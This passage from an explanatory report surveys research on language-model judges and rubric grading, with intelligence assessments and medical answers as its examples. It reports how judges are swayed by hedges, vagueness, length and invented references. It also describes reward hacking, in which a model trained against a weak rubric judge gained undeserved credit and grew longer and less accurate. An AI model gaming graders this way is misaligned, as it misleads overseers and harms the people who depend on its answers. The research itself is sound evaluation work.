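| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

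With GPT-4.1, the report-specific points hardly changed how the items ranked but cut the typical error by almost a third. The high-level check tended to give all items high scores, and a judge can score far too generously while still ranking texts fairly well. Such a check could help someone find the weakest reports, but an analyst couldn't rely on it to decide whether a draft meets the standards, because it would pass nearly every draft.

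When the judge used confirmation points alone, it marked reports down heavily for minor gaps, and with GPT-4.1 the correlation fell to 0.49. MESSALA's scores are in effect a compromise between a lenient reading and a harsh one.

Even the best version was typically off by almost a full point on a five-point scale, though stronger models have appeared since and may do better. The human benchmark is not very reliable either. When two experienced people tried the checklist on ten reports, they agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for only a little over 60 percent of the items, though the researchers later reworded the worst ones. The comparison also can't show whether the judge would detect that an analyst had missed an attack, because every real report had concluded that its alert was harmless.

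### Reports with the reasoning taken out

A second experiment is more relevant to empty wording. Okada and colleagues damaged good reports in ways that practitioners often see. To hide the reasons for a judgment, for example, they kept the conclusion and the observed facts but removed the assumptions, the comparisons with normal behavior and the links between evidence and conclusion. They also replaced words like "because" with vaguer ones. The result still looked like a finished report. They checked whether the judge's comments identified the damage.

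| Method | Clearly identified | Partly identified | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level check | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| MESSALA | 29 | 9 | 6 |

The researchers report that MESSALA caught 86.4 percent of the defects, including partial hits. Counting only clear hits, it caught 66 percent and the high-level check caught 36 percent. The researchers judged the hits themselves, using criteria they had agreed in advance, but the gap is large and in the expected direction. In one damaged report, the high-level check passed the account of why the alert occurred because the text mentioned the devices' roles and known weaknesses. MESSALA flagged the lack of any explanation of how a fault in those devices would affect the building.

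Three practitioners also rated the judge's comments on 18 reports. They gave MESSALA 4.67 out of 5 for specificity, against 2.67 for the high-level check, but the high-level check scored higher for accuracy, 4.00 to 3.67. MESSALA's detailed comments sometimes focused on trivial points, while the high-level check's comments were general enough to contain few errors, which is the same advantage a stock caveat has over a specific explanation.

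A language model also rated the comments on the full set of reports, and gave the high-level ones 4.03 for specificity. The human raters saw fewer reports, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a difference of well over a point suggests that the model scored general remarks more leniently.

### What automation offers, and what it cannot see

Speed is the clearest argument for automated checks. Using GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA graded a short report against ten criteria in 196 seconds for about four cents, while a manager's feedback takes more than half an hour. At that rate, the 64 Melbourne reports would take about three and a half hours, compared with four days for each human rater, though the reports and criteria differ.

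A checking program could also be more consistent than human raters, who often disagree about the same report, because it would apply one reading of each standard to everyone. Okada and colleagues used settings that make a model choose its most likely wording each time, which should keep repeated scores close together. But a predictable checker is also easier to write for. If it always accepts "several sources of varying reliability," analysts will find that out sooner than they would with a changing panel of colleagues.

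Checkers, like the standards themselves, are probably most useful for catching omissions. A checker can alert a tired analyst who has forgotten to give any source, even if it can't tell a good source note from a bad one.

Automatic scores can also rank two texts in the wrong order. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot test in which a sparse summary of a cyber incident outscored a detailed one that analysts preferred. They attribute this to measures that reward overlap in wording with a reference text. Because of this result, they had human experts grade their models' accounts of attackers and causes, including how well the accounts credited their sources. This is only one example, and the measures involved are cruder than a language-model judge.

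The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that finished reports usually omit the hypotheses and source biases the analyst considered. A checker that reads only the report can't determine whether "other explanations remain possible" is based on a week of work or on none. The article proposes keeping a searchable log of the analysis, which a checker could use to compare the caveat with the work behind it. Someone would have to make sure that a model didn't fill the log with invented deliberation.

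Machine-written drafts make this harder. A language model can present a wrong hypothesis in confident prose, with the orderly structure that reviewers associate with careful thought. If the model also writes the caveats, a hurried analyst may assume that someone has weighed the doubts. Edmondson, a senior US naval intelligence analyst, argues in the 2026 essay *Judgment Under tempo* that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can slowly wear down analysts' restraint, usually without causing an immediate error. A checker that passes polished drafts quickly would add to that pressure.

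*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that collection and analysis had received far more attention than verification and reporting. It found no shared benchmark for comparing systems. More than twenty of the studies raised concerns about AI inventing information, but only one measured how often this happened across an open-source intelligence system's whole process.

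None of these works trains or grades a language model on ICD 203 and counts the stock caveats that result. An agency may have done so without publishing it. The Panasonic experiment is the closest, but it removed reasoning from reports and never added empty caveats to see whether the scores rose. A researcher could run that test with few resources by appending the last three sentences of Assessment A to a set of finished products, grading each product with and without them, and comparing the scores.

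## What language-model judges do with uncertain wording, length and references

Several groups of researchers have added hedges to short factual answers and compared the verdicts of language-model judges. Most found that hedges lower the score. These experiments test part of a common complaint, that the judges favor cautious wording and so a few hedges will raise the score of almost any text. If that were true, Assessment A's stock caveats would raise its score however someone graded it.

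### The same answer with and without doubt

The most detailed test is EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its first part uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. People had already marked these answers right or wrong. The researchers collected the 20 phrases of doubt and the 20 phrases of certainty that language models produce most often, then had GPT-4o work them into the answers, using the more common phrases more often. Each answer therefore has a plain, a certain and a doubtful version. In one doubtful version, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" comes before the name of a television character. Human annotators checked the correctness of the answers and reworded any that sounded unnatural.

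Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one of three versions of GPT-4's answer, and decided whether that version was correct. The added phrases did not change what the answer claimed, so an ideal judge would give all three versions the same verdict. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right, certain | Right, doubtful | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong, doubtful |
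|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer right answers when the wording was uncertain. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 19.8 percent of the right answers, and nearly all of those changes (19.4 points) were from "correct" to "incorrect," so they were not random. GPT-4-turbo, the exception, accepted slightly more answers, both right and wrong, when the wording was uncertain. The effect was smaller for New Bing's answers, at 6.6 points for GPT-4o.

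Doubtful wording also led most judges to reject more wrong answers, but this came from the same habit, not from better grading. Llama-3-8B accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they were worded plainly and about an eighth when they were worded doubtfully, even though it had the same reference answers in both cases.

In EMBER's second part, each judge chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. Each judge saw all 823 pairs in both orders, because judges often favor a response based on whether it comes first or second. The table shows how often each judge chose the right response.

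| Judge | Both plain | Only the wrong one doubtful | Only the right one doubtful | Right one doubtful, wrong one certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 94.1 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 90.4 | 58.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 90.3 |

Here even GPT-4-turbo gave lower scores to responses that expressed doubt. Expressing certainty also lowered scores slightly, so a correct response that expressed doubt did slightly better against a competing response that expressed certainty than against one that expressed neither.

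The wording affected human graders far less than it affected the language-model judges. Nine annotators, three for each version, graded 100 of the factual answers. Their accuracy was 87.3 percent on both the plain and certain versions and 87.0 percent on the doubtful one.

When Llama-3-70B judged two GPT models, the stronger one won 58.6 percent of comparisons. After the researchers added phrases of doubt to the stronger model's responses alone, it won 22.8 percent, so a developer who relied on that judge would have picked the weaker model.

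These results contradict the claim that judges favor hedging in general, at least for this kind of grading. EMBER's hedges were also stock caveats, since "I'm not sure, but" fits any answer and gives no reason for the doubt. But the questions had known answers, such as the first prime number above 50, so a reader would have no use for a caveat. The defense minister does need to know about the ammunition pier, and EMBER can't show whether a judge would also mark down Analyst B's specific doubt.

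### Reward models and confident mistakes

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score for quality. The reward model learns from examples in which people or other models have chosen the better of two answers. Its grading is holistic because it has no list of criteria.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a public ranking. They began by setting out how a reward model $r$ that can do the task should order four versions of an answer:

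$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

Under this order, a hedge may lower the score of a right answer but not of a wrong one. All five reward models violated the second condition, scoring a plain wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. When the right answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

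Fein and colleagues could remove much of this preference without retraining. A reward model turns a text into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before it computes the score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then deleted whatever part of each text's list lay along that direction:

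$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After the change, each model still scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and scored hedged answers higher where it had not. Accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1 percent. The original bias against hedges was therefore of little use, and it had hidden the models' reasonable ability to favor hedges when doubt was appropriate.

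A judge that can't check an answer is partly justified in treating a hedge as a warning sign. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined the hedges that language models add without prompting and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.2 percent for unhedged ones. But three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Someone given a random wrong answer and a random right one, with only the hedging to tell them apart, would succeed about 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

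The same study found that models rarely express the more useful kind of doubt. When a question left out a detail that the answer depended on, models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 attempts.

### Newer judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three judges newer than EMBER's. They had a language model rewrite answers to questions about common misconceptions, so that the wrong answer used phrases like "it is definitively established that" and the right one used phrases like "it is possible that." Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0 percent of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8 percent and gpt-oss-120b 92.4 percent. The corresponding figures in EMBER, in the last column of the second table, ranged from 52 to 90 percent.

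The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and Yin and colleagues did not report how the judges did on the original answers. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to tone. Even so, judges that can recognize the right answer now seem to accept few wrong ones because of a confident tone alone.

A judge usually can't check a new intelligence assessment against a known answer, and this may matter. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested language-model judges for twelve biases in *Justice or Prejudice?* and found that the judges were swayed more on a set of everyday requests than on a set of factual questions. They suggest that the everyday answers were closer in quality, so irrelevant features could more easily change the verdict. Two competent assessments of the same fleet would also be close in quality.

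### Vague answers do better than doubtful ones

There is evidence that judges reward empty writing, but it concerns vagueness. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 questions about language technology and produced two answers to each, one specific and one made of broad claims. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer mentions reduced visceral fat and diabetes risk, while the vague one lists better weight, health and well-being.

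A model that rewrites an answer in this way may change other things as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote each answer to make it vague, then rewrote the vague version to make it specific again, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and their majority view served as the standard.

Four reward models differed from that majority on more than half of the vague-specific pairs, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Three language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) showed the same tendency. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this may be because vague statements are harder to prove false and so attract fewer penalties in the models' training examples. One of the Melbourne raters described the same incentive for human analysts.

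An answer can be vague without expressing doubt, as in "Exercise supports health." Of Assessment A's caveats, "this judgment carries some uncertainty" resembles EMBER's doubtful phrases, while "several sources of varying reliability" expresses no doubt but is uninformative. On this evidence, a judge comparing whole texts might penalize the first caveat and tolerate or even reward the second. No one has tested the two together, and the judges studied are at least a generation behind current ones.

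### Length

Stock caveats make a text longer, and length alone can affect a judge. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for this bias using answers to school mathematics problems. They compared right answers of about 171 words, wrong ones of about 184, and right ones padded to about 477 without changing their substance. A judge with no length bias would prefer the right answer equally often whether or not it was padded. The oldest model favored padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training examples to remove that preference, had overcorrected and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded right one.

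The alternative is to estimate the effect of length from ordinary answers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed choices between pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. People had chosen between the answers in 12,249 pairs from one collection and 169 from another, and four judges then chose between the same pairs. In simplified form, the statistical model was

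$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\Delta L + \beta_C\,\Delta C + \dots$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $\Delta C$ is the difference in the number of citations, and further terms cover such things as how much content only one answer contains. The coefficient $\beta_L$ shows how far length sways the choice when the other measured features are equal.

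In the smaller collection, an increase of one standard deviation in the length difference raised an answer's chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with Llama as the judge, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen. A fourth judge, Skywork, which was trained specifically to compare answers, showed no significant effect. People favored longer answers even more strongly in that collection, by 21.4 points, so a preference for length is not always a mistake. In the larger collection, people had no reliable preference.

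Length-controlled scoring uses an equation of this kind to estimate which answer would have won if both had been equally long. Suppose system A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are 300 words longer than its rival's. If each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds, length accounts for 0.6. Subtracting that leaves −0.19, so A would win about 45 percent of comparisons at equal length.

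Correcting for length can remove too much. Analyst B's assessment is longer than a bare prediction because it contains more evidence, and in an equation without a good measure of evidence, the value of that evidence may be counted as an effect of length. Fein and colleagues add that a correction that works on average across many questions may not work among several answers to one question, which is the comparison that matters in training.

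Length still affects some current judges. Yin and colleagues tested judges for length bias in mathematics and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b chose the right answer about 95 percent of the time, but Gemma 4 26B only 76 percent. Gemma's accuracy rose to 92 percent when it had to review its verdict for length bias and then decide again.

In a text like Assessment A, length and expressions of doubt may have opposite effects on a judge's score. EMBER tested hedges only a few words long, so its results don't show how a whole paragraph of caveats would affect the score.

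### References that look right

Invented references mislead judges much more than a confident tone does. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 make up a source and attach it to one of two answers. In their example, a nonexistent textbook is cited, with a page number, to support the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. They then counted how often the judge's choice stayed the same. Because a judge's choice sometimes varies even when the answers don't, they also repeated the comparison with nothing altered.

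GPT-4o kept its choice 92.5 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 78.7 percent of the time when a reference was added to one answer. For the original ChatGPT, the figures were 90.6 and 66.2 percent. GPT-4-turbo was hardly affected, at 85.6 and 84.6 percent. The judges' explanations sometimes gave a cited source as the reason for preferring an answer. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

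Yin and colleagues tested the same idea on newer judges by adding fake studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer and the results of two remedies: warning the judge about fake authority beforehand, and having it review its verdict afterward.

| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer has invented references | With a warning beforehand | With a review afterward |
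|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Gemma did no better than chance against invented references. The warning helped every judge more than the review did. According to Yin and colleagues, this was because the reviewing model often recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still judged the original verdict fair because the answer was relevant to the question.

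These tests combined false claims with false references. A more realistic problem for an intelligence service is a real reference that doesn't support the sentence it is attached to. Hou and colleagues came close to testing this when they altered the reference lists of scientific answers but not the text. Changing the years or scrambling the words of the titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to a different work, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

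The judges could see scrambled titles, but they could not open links, which is usually the only way to notice a swapped address. They were also poor at spotting some visible faults. Publication dates in the future, which are impossible, hurt an answer less than wrong dates in the past. People marked an answer down when its citation numbers did not match the reference list, but the judges showed no comparable reaction.

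Citations can also mislead models when they write. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that seven models gave more false answers when a claim came with a citation, whether the citation was real or invented. A model that drafts an assessment and then checks it could therefore accept the same bad reference twice.

These experiments show how judges react to planted references, but they don't measure how often the references in ordinary AI-written reports fail to support their claims. Even so, they show that "Contains a source note" is a risky criterion, because a judge that sees only the finished text can only tell whether the note looks right. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents, which the human raters had.

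### When the question is about uncertainty

Most of these judges marked hedges down, but in the Varenian example the judge has to give Assessment A three points for a hedge. In the first part of EMBER, judges answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the answer was correct, and most still penalized expressions of doubt. That result doesn't fit the explanation that judges penalize hedges when comparing whole answers but reward them when working through a checklist.

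A better explanation is that a hedge's effect depends on what the judge is asked. If the question is about correctness or overall quality, a hedge can affect the verdict only indirectly, as a sign of weakness, whereas a judge asked whether the text states uncertainty is looking for the hedge itself. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which put both questions to one judge about the same texts.

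The instructions that rubric researchers give their judges can allow formulaic hedges to earn credit. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the judge must reply to each criterion with only "PRESENT" or "NOT_PRESENT". Under a prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), the judge must consider one criterion and ignore other aspects of quality. It must also go by meaning rather than keywords, which is sensible but wouldn't stop a stock caveat from meeting the criterion if it does state uncertainty.

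A scoring guide can even give an answer a higher score for hedging. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point scale for honesty that treats "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty. An entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, while an answer with significant mistakes gets 2 or 3 on the same basis. Scoring confident errors lower is reasonable because they do more harm, but the extra point goes to any expression of doubt, including one unrelated to the mistake.

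A rubric can also penalize hedging. At least one developer has trained a large model using rules that forbid disclaimers and hedging, and has acknowledged that the model may sound too certain as a result. Similar judges could therefore raise or lower the score of the same sentence, depending on the criterion they are given.

Some rubric designers treat hedging as a way to exploit a checklist. *PReMISE* (2026) lists "pervasive strategic hedging" and invented citations among the warning signs of an answer written to please a rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a model to search rubrics for criteria that an evasive answer could pass. It would flag, for example, a criterion that rewards an answer for labeling assumed values as assumptions, which is close to what the tradecraft standard on distinguishing information from judgment requires. These warnings show what designers expect, but don't measure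 how often it happens.

The EMBER figures give a rough idea of which effect would be larger on a mixed rubric. Suppose an author adds a stock caveat to an assessment that states no uncertainty. On the four-item rubric from the Varenian example, the caveat earns 3 points for "States uncertainty," but it might also make the judge less willing to pass "Makes a clear judgment," worth 2 points. If the chance of passing fell by 19 percentage points, as GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers did, the expected loss would be 0.19 × 2, or 0.38 points, leaving a net gain of about 2.6. Even Llama-3-8B's 47-percentage-point fall would leave a gain of about 2.1. Holistic grading gives no separate points for stating uncertainty, so only the loss would remain.

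Holistic grading is still risky for intelligence work. A judge that gives higher scores to confident wording would encourage analysts to leave out their doubts, a failing the commission on Iraq found in the agencies' reporting.

A researcher could test the explanation directly with three versions of each assessment: one with no caveat, one with a stock caveat, and one with a specific doubt like Analyst B's. The same judge would give each version an overall mark and then answer the question about uncertainty. If the explanation is right, adding the stock caveat should lower the overall mark or leave it unchanged, but the assessment should still pass the uncertainty criterion. The version with the specific doubt would show whether the judge distinguishes a useful caveat from an empty one, either in the overall mark or in the answer about uncertainty.

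## Medical answers trained against a rubric

The tests of judges used finished texts, but Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens in medicine and science when a judge's rubric score also trains the model. No one has published such an experiment on intelligence assessments. Theirs is the closest substitute because most of their criteria require an answer to include certain content, and some require a disclaimer.

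### Why developers turned to rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues reported the 31 percent improvement on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, for which doctors wrote the grading criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, rubrics improved results by up to 7 percent over the same baseline. That gain is smaller but easier to trust, because an answer key leaves little room for lenient grading.

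Rubrics also make cheap judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that doctors had approved, had a language model write a worse version of each, and checked how often judges of different sizes scored the approved answer higher. Every judge did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. (The instructions for making an answer worse included removing disclaimers as well as replacing specific advice with generalities, so the test treated both as signs of quality.)

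*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for everyday requests. Of the training methods it compared, only checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. In early trials, however, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. An overview can mention every item on a checklist without providing any of them. The researchers then added a requirement that responses address the request directly.

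The HealthBench result has a weakness because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as both the training judge and the examiner, so any habit of that judge could have raised both the reward and the final score. Their best version also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten, rather than add up points. Gunjal and two of those colleagues later worked with Mahmoud on the study that tested GPT-4o-mini against stronger judges.

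### Two training judges and a panel

The main model in that study was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It was trained on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric written by language models. The settings of the four main runs differed only in the field and the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which costs much more to run.

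A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Its grades had no effect on training. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a better reference than the training judge but not as the truth, since all four are language models and may share a blind spot.

They also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to recognizing passes and recognizing failures. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, which is within the panel's range, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it overrules that judge.

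### How much of the new credit was undeserved

During training, the judge begins to award points that it used to withhold. Some of them reflect better answers and others reflect the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise each is 0.

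Suppose a model is learning to write about the Varenian fleet, and at one check the judge credits its draft only with a clear judgment, worth 2 points. Twenty-five steps later, the judge also credits a new draft with naming the cause of the uncertainty (3 points), weighing an alternative (3) and identifying a source (2). All three panel models find no cause of uncertainty in the text, two of them also reject the alternative, and none rejects the source. The exploitation rate is 3/(3 + 3 + 2), or 37.5 percent. The clear judgment is excluded because it earned credit earlier. The alternative does not count as undeserved because one panel model accepted it, and this requirement that the panel be unanimous makes the measure conservative.

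| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no panel model could find in the answers. When the researchers repeated this run with models two and four times the size, the rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

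A rate of 65 percent means that 65 percent of new credit was false, not 65 percent of the whole reward. A criterion also counts as new each time the judge drops it and credits it again. Once real progress slows, such borderline cases probably make up more of the new credit, so the increase in the rate may overstate how much the model's behavior had changed.

By other measures, though, the model got worse later in the same run. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, and the HealthBench score rose from 21.4 percent to 29.3 percent before falling to 27.7 percent. Meanwhile, the reward from the weak judge used in training kept rising, so a developer watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop. The model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its HealthBench gain.

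### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the logical mistake behind each one without mentioning the subject matter, then sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The table illustrates each kind with an invented criterion for an intelligence assessment and a sentence that would wrongly pass it.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly passes |
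|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | States the level of confidence and the reason for it | "We have moderate confidence in this judgment." |
| Treating something implied as if the text stated it | 34.6% | Explains why the alternative is less likely | "Two supply ships went too. A routine exercise remains possible." |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | Identifies who counted the warships | "The assessment draws on several sources of varying reliability." |

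In the middle row, the judge fills in the argument the writer left out, using the fact that a fleet on a short exercise has little need for supply ships. A well-informed human reviewer could easily do the same.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Judges did this even though they had all been instructed to fail a criterion unless the answer met all of it. Many tradecraft standards also combine requirements. The one on uncertainty, for example, requires the likelihood, the analyst's confidence and the reasons. A checklist that copied the directive word for word would therefore invite the same mistake.

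The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training.

### Detecting the trouble without a second judge

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself, which they named the self-internalization gap. They calculated it in four steps:

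1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each answer, as an average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), with the rubric still in view.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

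If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the model's default answers resemble what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Across the four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 training steps of the reward's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, and a developer could have stopped training at that point.

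The gap is measured against an answer written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If the criteria reward stock caveats, a model that adopts them will close the gap. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though other graders thought the answers were getting worse.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The three panel models compared two answers to each of 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of the questions when they graded against the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4 percent when they graded holistically.

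A separate tally by majority vote, which leaves out ties, gives slightly different percentages. Rubric grading favored the trained model on 86.3% of its 432 questions, and holistic grading favored the original on 82.2%. The two methods split this way on 304 questions and the opposite way on only 8.

In the holistic comparison, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
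|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The same graders produced both sets of preferences, so weak graders can't explain the reversal. The rubric gave credit for completeness and deducted little for faults in other areas.

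The holistic graders, however, had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short answer with none. Milder wording might have produced a smaller margin. The result was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where rubric grading favored the trained model on 68 percent of the untied pairs and holistic grading favored the original on 57 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That can't be the whole explanation, because holistic grading does not use the rubrics, and its overall mark fell by only 0.24 on these questions, against 1.02 on the others. The answers to HealthBench questions had also grown less in length, by two-thirds instead of nearly threefold.

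Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run for each combination of judge and field, so chance might have affected any of the results. Later work makes chance an unlikely explanation for the medical result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical data with an ordinary rubric reward. The trained model beat the original in only 10.6 percent of holistic comparisons on the medical test questions.

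*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and three runs. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In one case, the trained model first mentioned calling an ambulance more than two thousand characters into its answer. Cutting the answers by 42 percent left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length was not the only problem.

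The effect of rubric training varies by field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two holistic judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers, on 66 and 94 percent of pairs. In science the judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model on 1 percent of pairs and the other on 90 percent. Both almost always preferred the trained model for creative and practical writing. The medical result may extend to intelligence assessments, where one buried or mistaken judgment can also outweigh many correct details, but this is an argument by analogy.

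### Why contents are easier to list than faults

To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6 percent, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how often answers met each type before and after training with the strong judge. The last column multiplies the change by the weight to give the points each type added to the overall score.

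| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Makes no incorrect statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
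| Avoids some other named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain before seeing any bad ones. Faults are harder to list in advance because they depend on what the model writes, which changes during training. For the Varenian question, the writer could list the warships, the supply ships and the storm in a few minutes. To list the possible faults, the same person would have to foresee that one draft will misdate the departure, another will confuse Osk with a different island, and a third will bury the judgment under a history of the quarrel.

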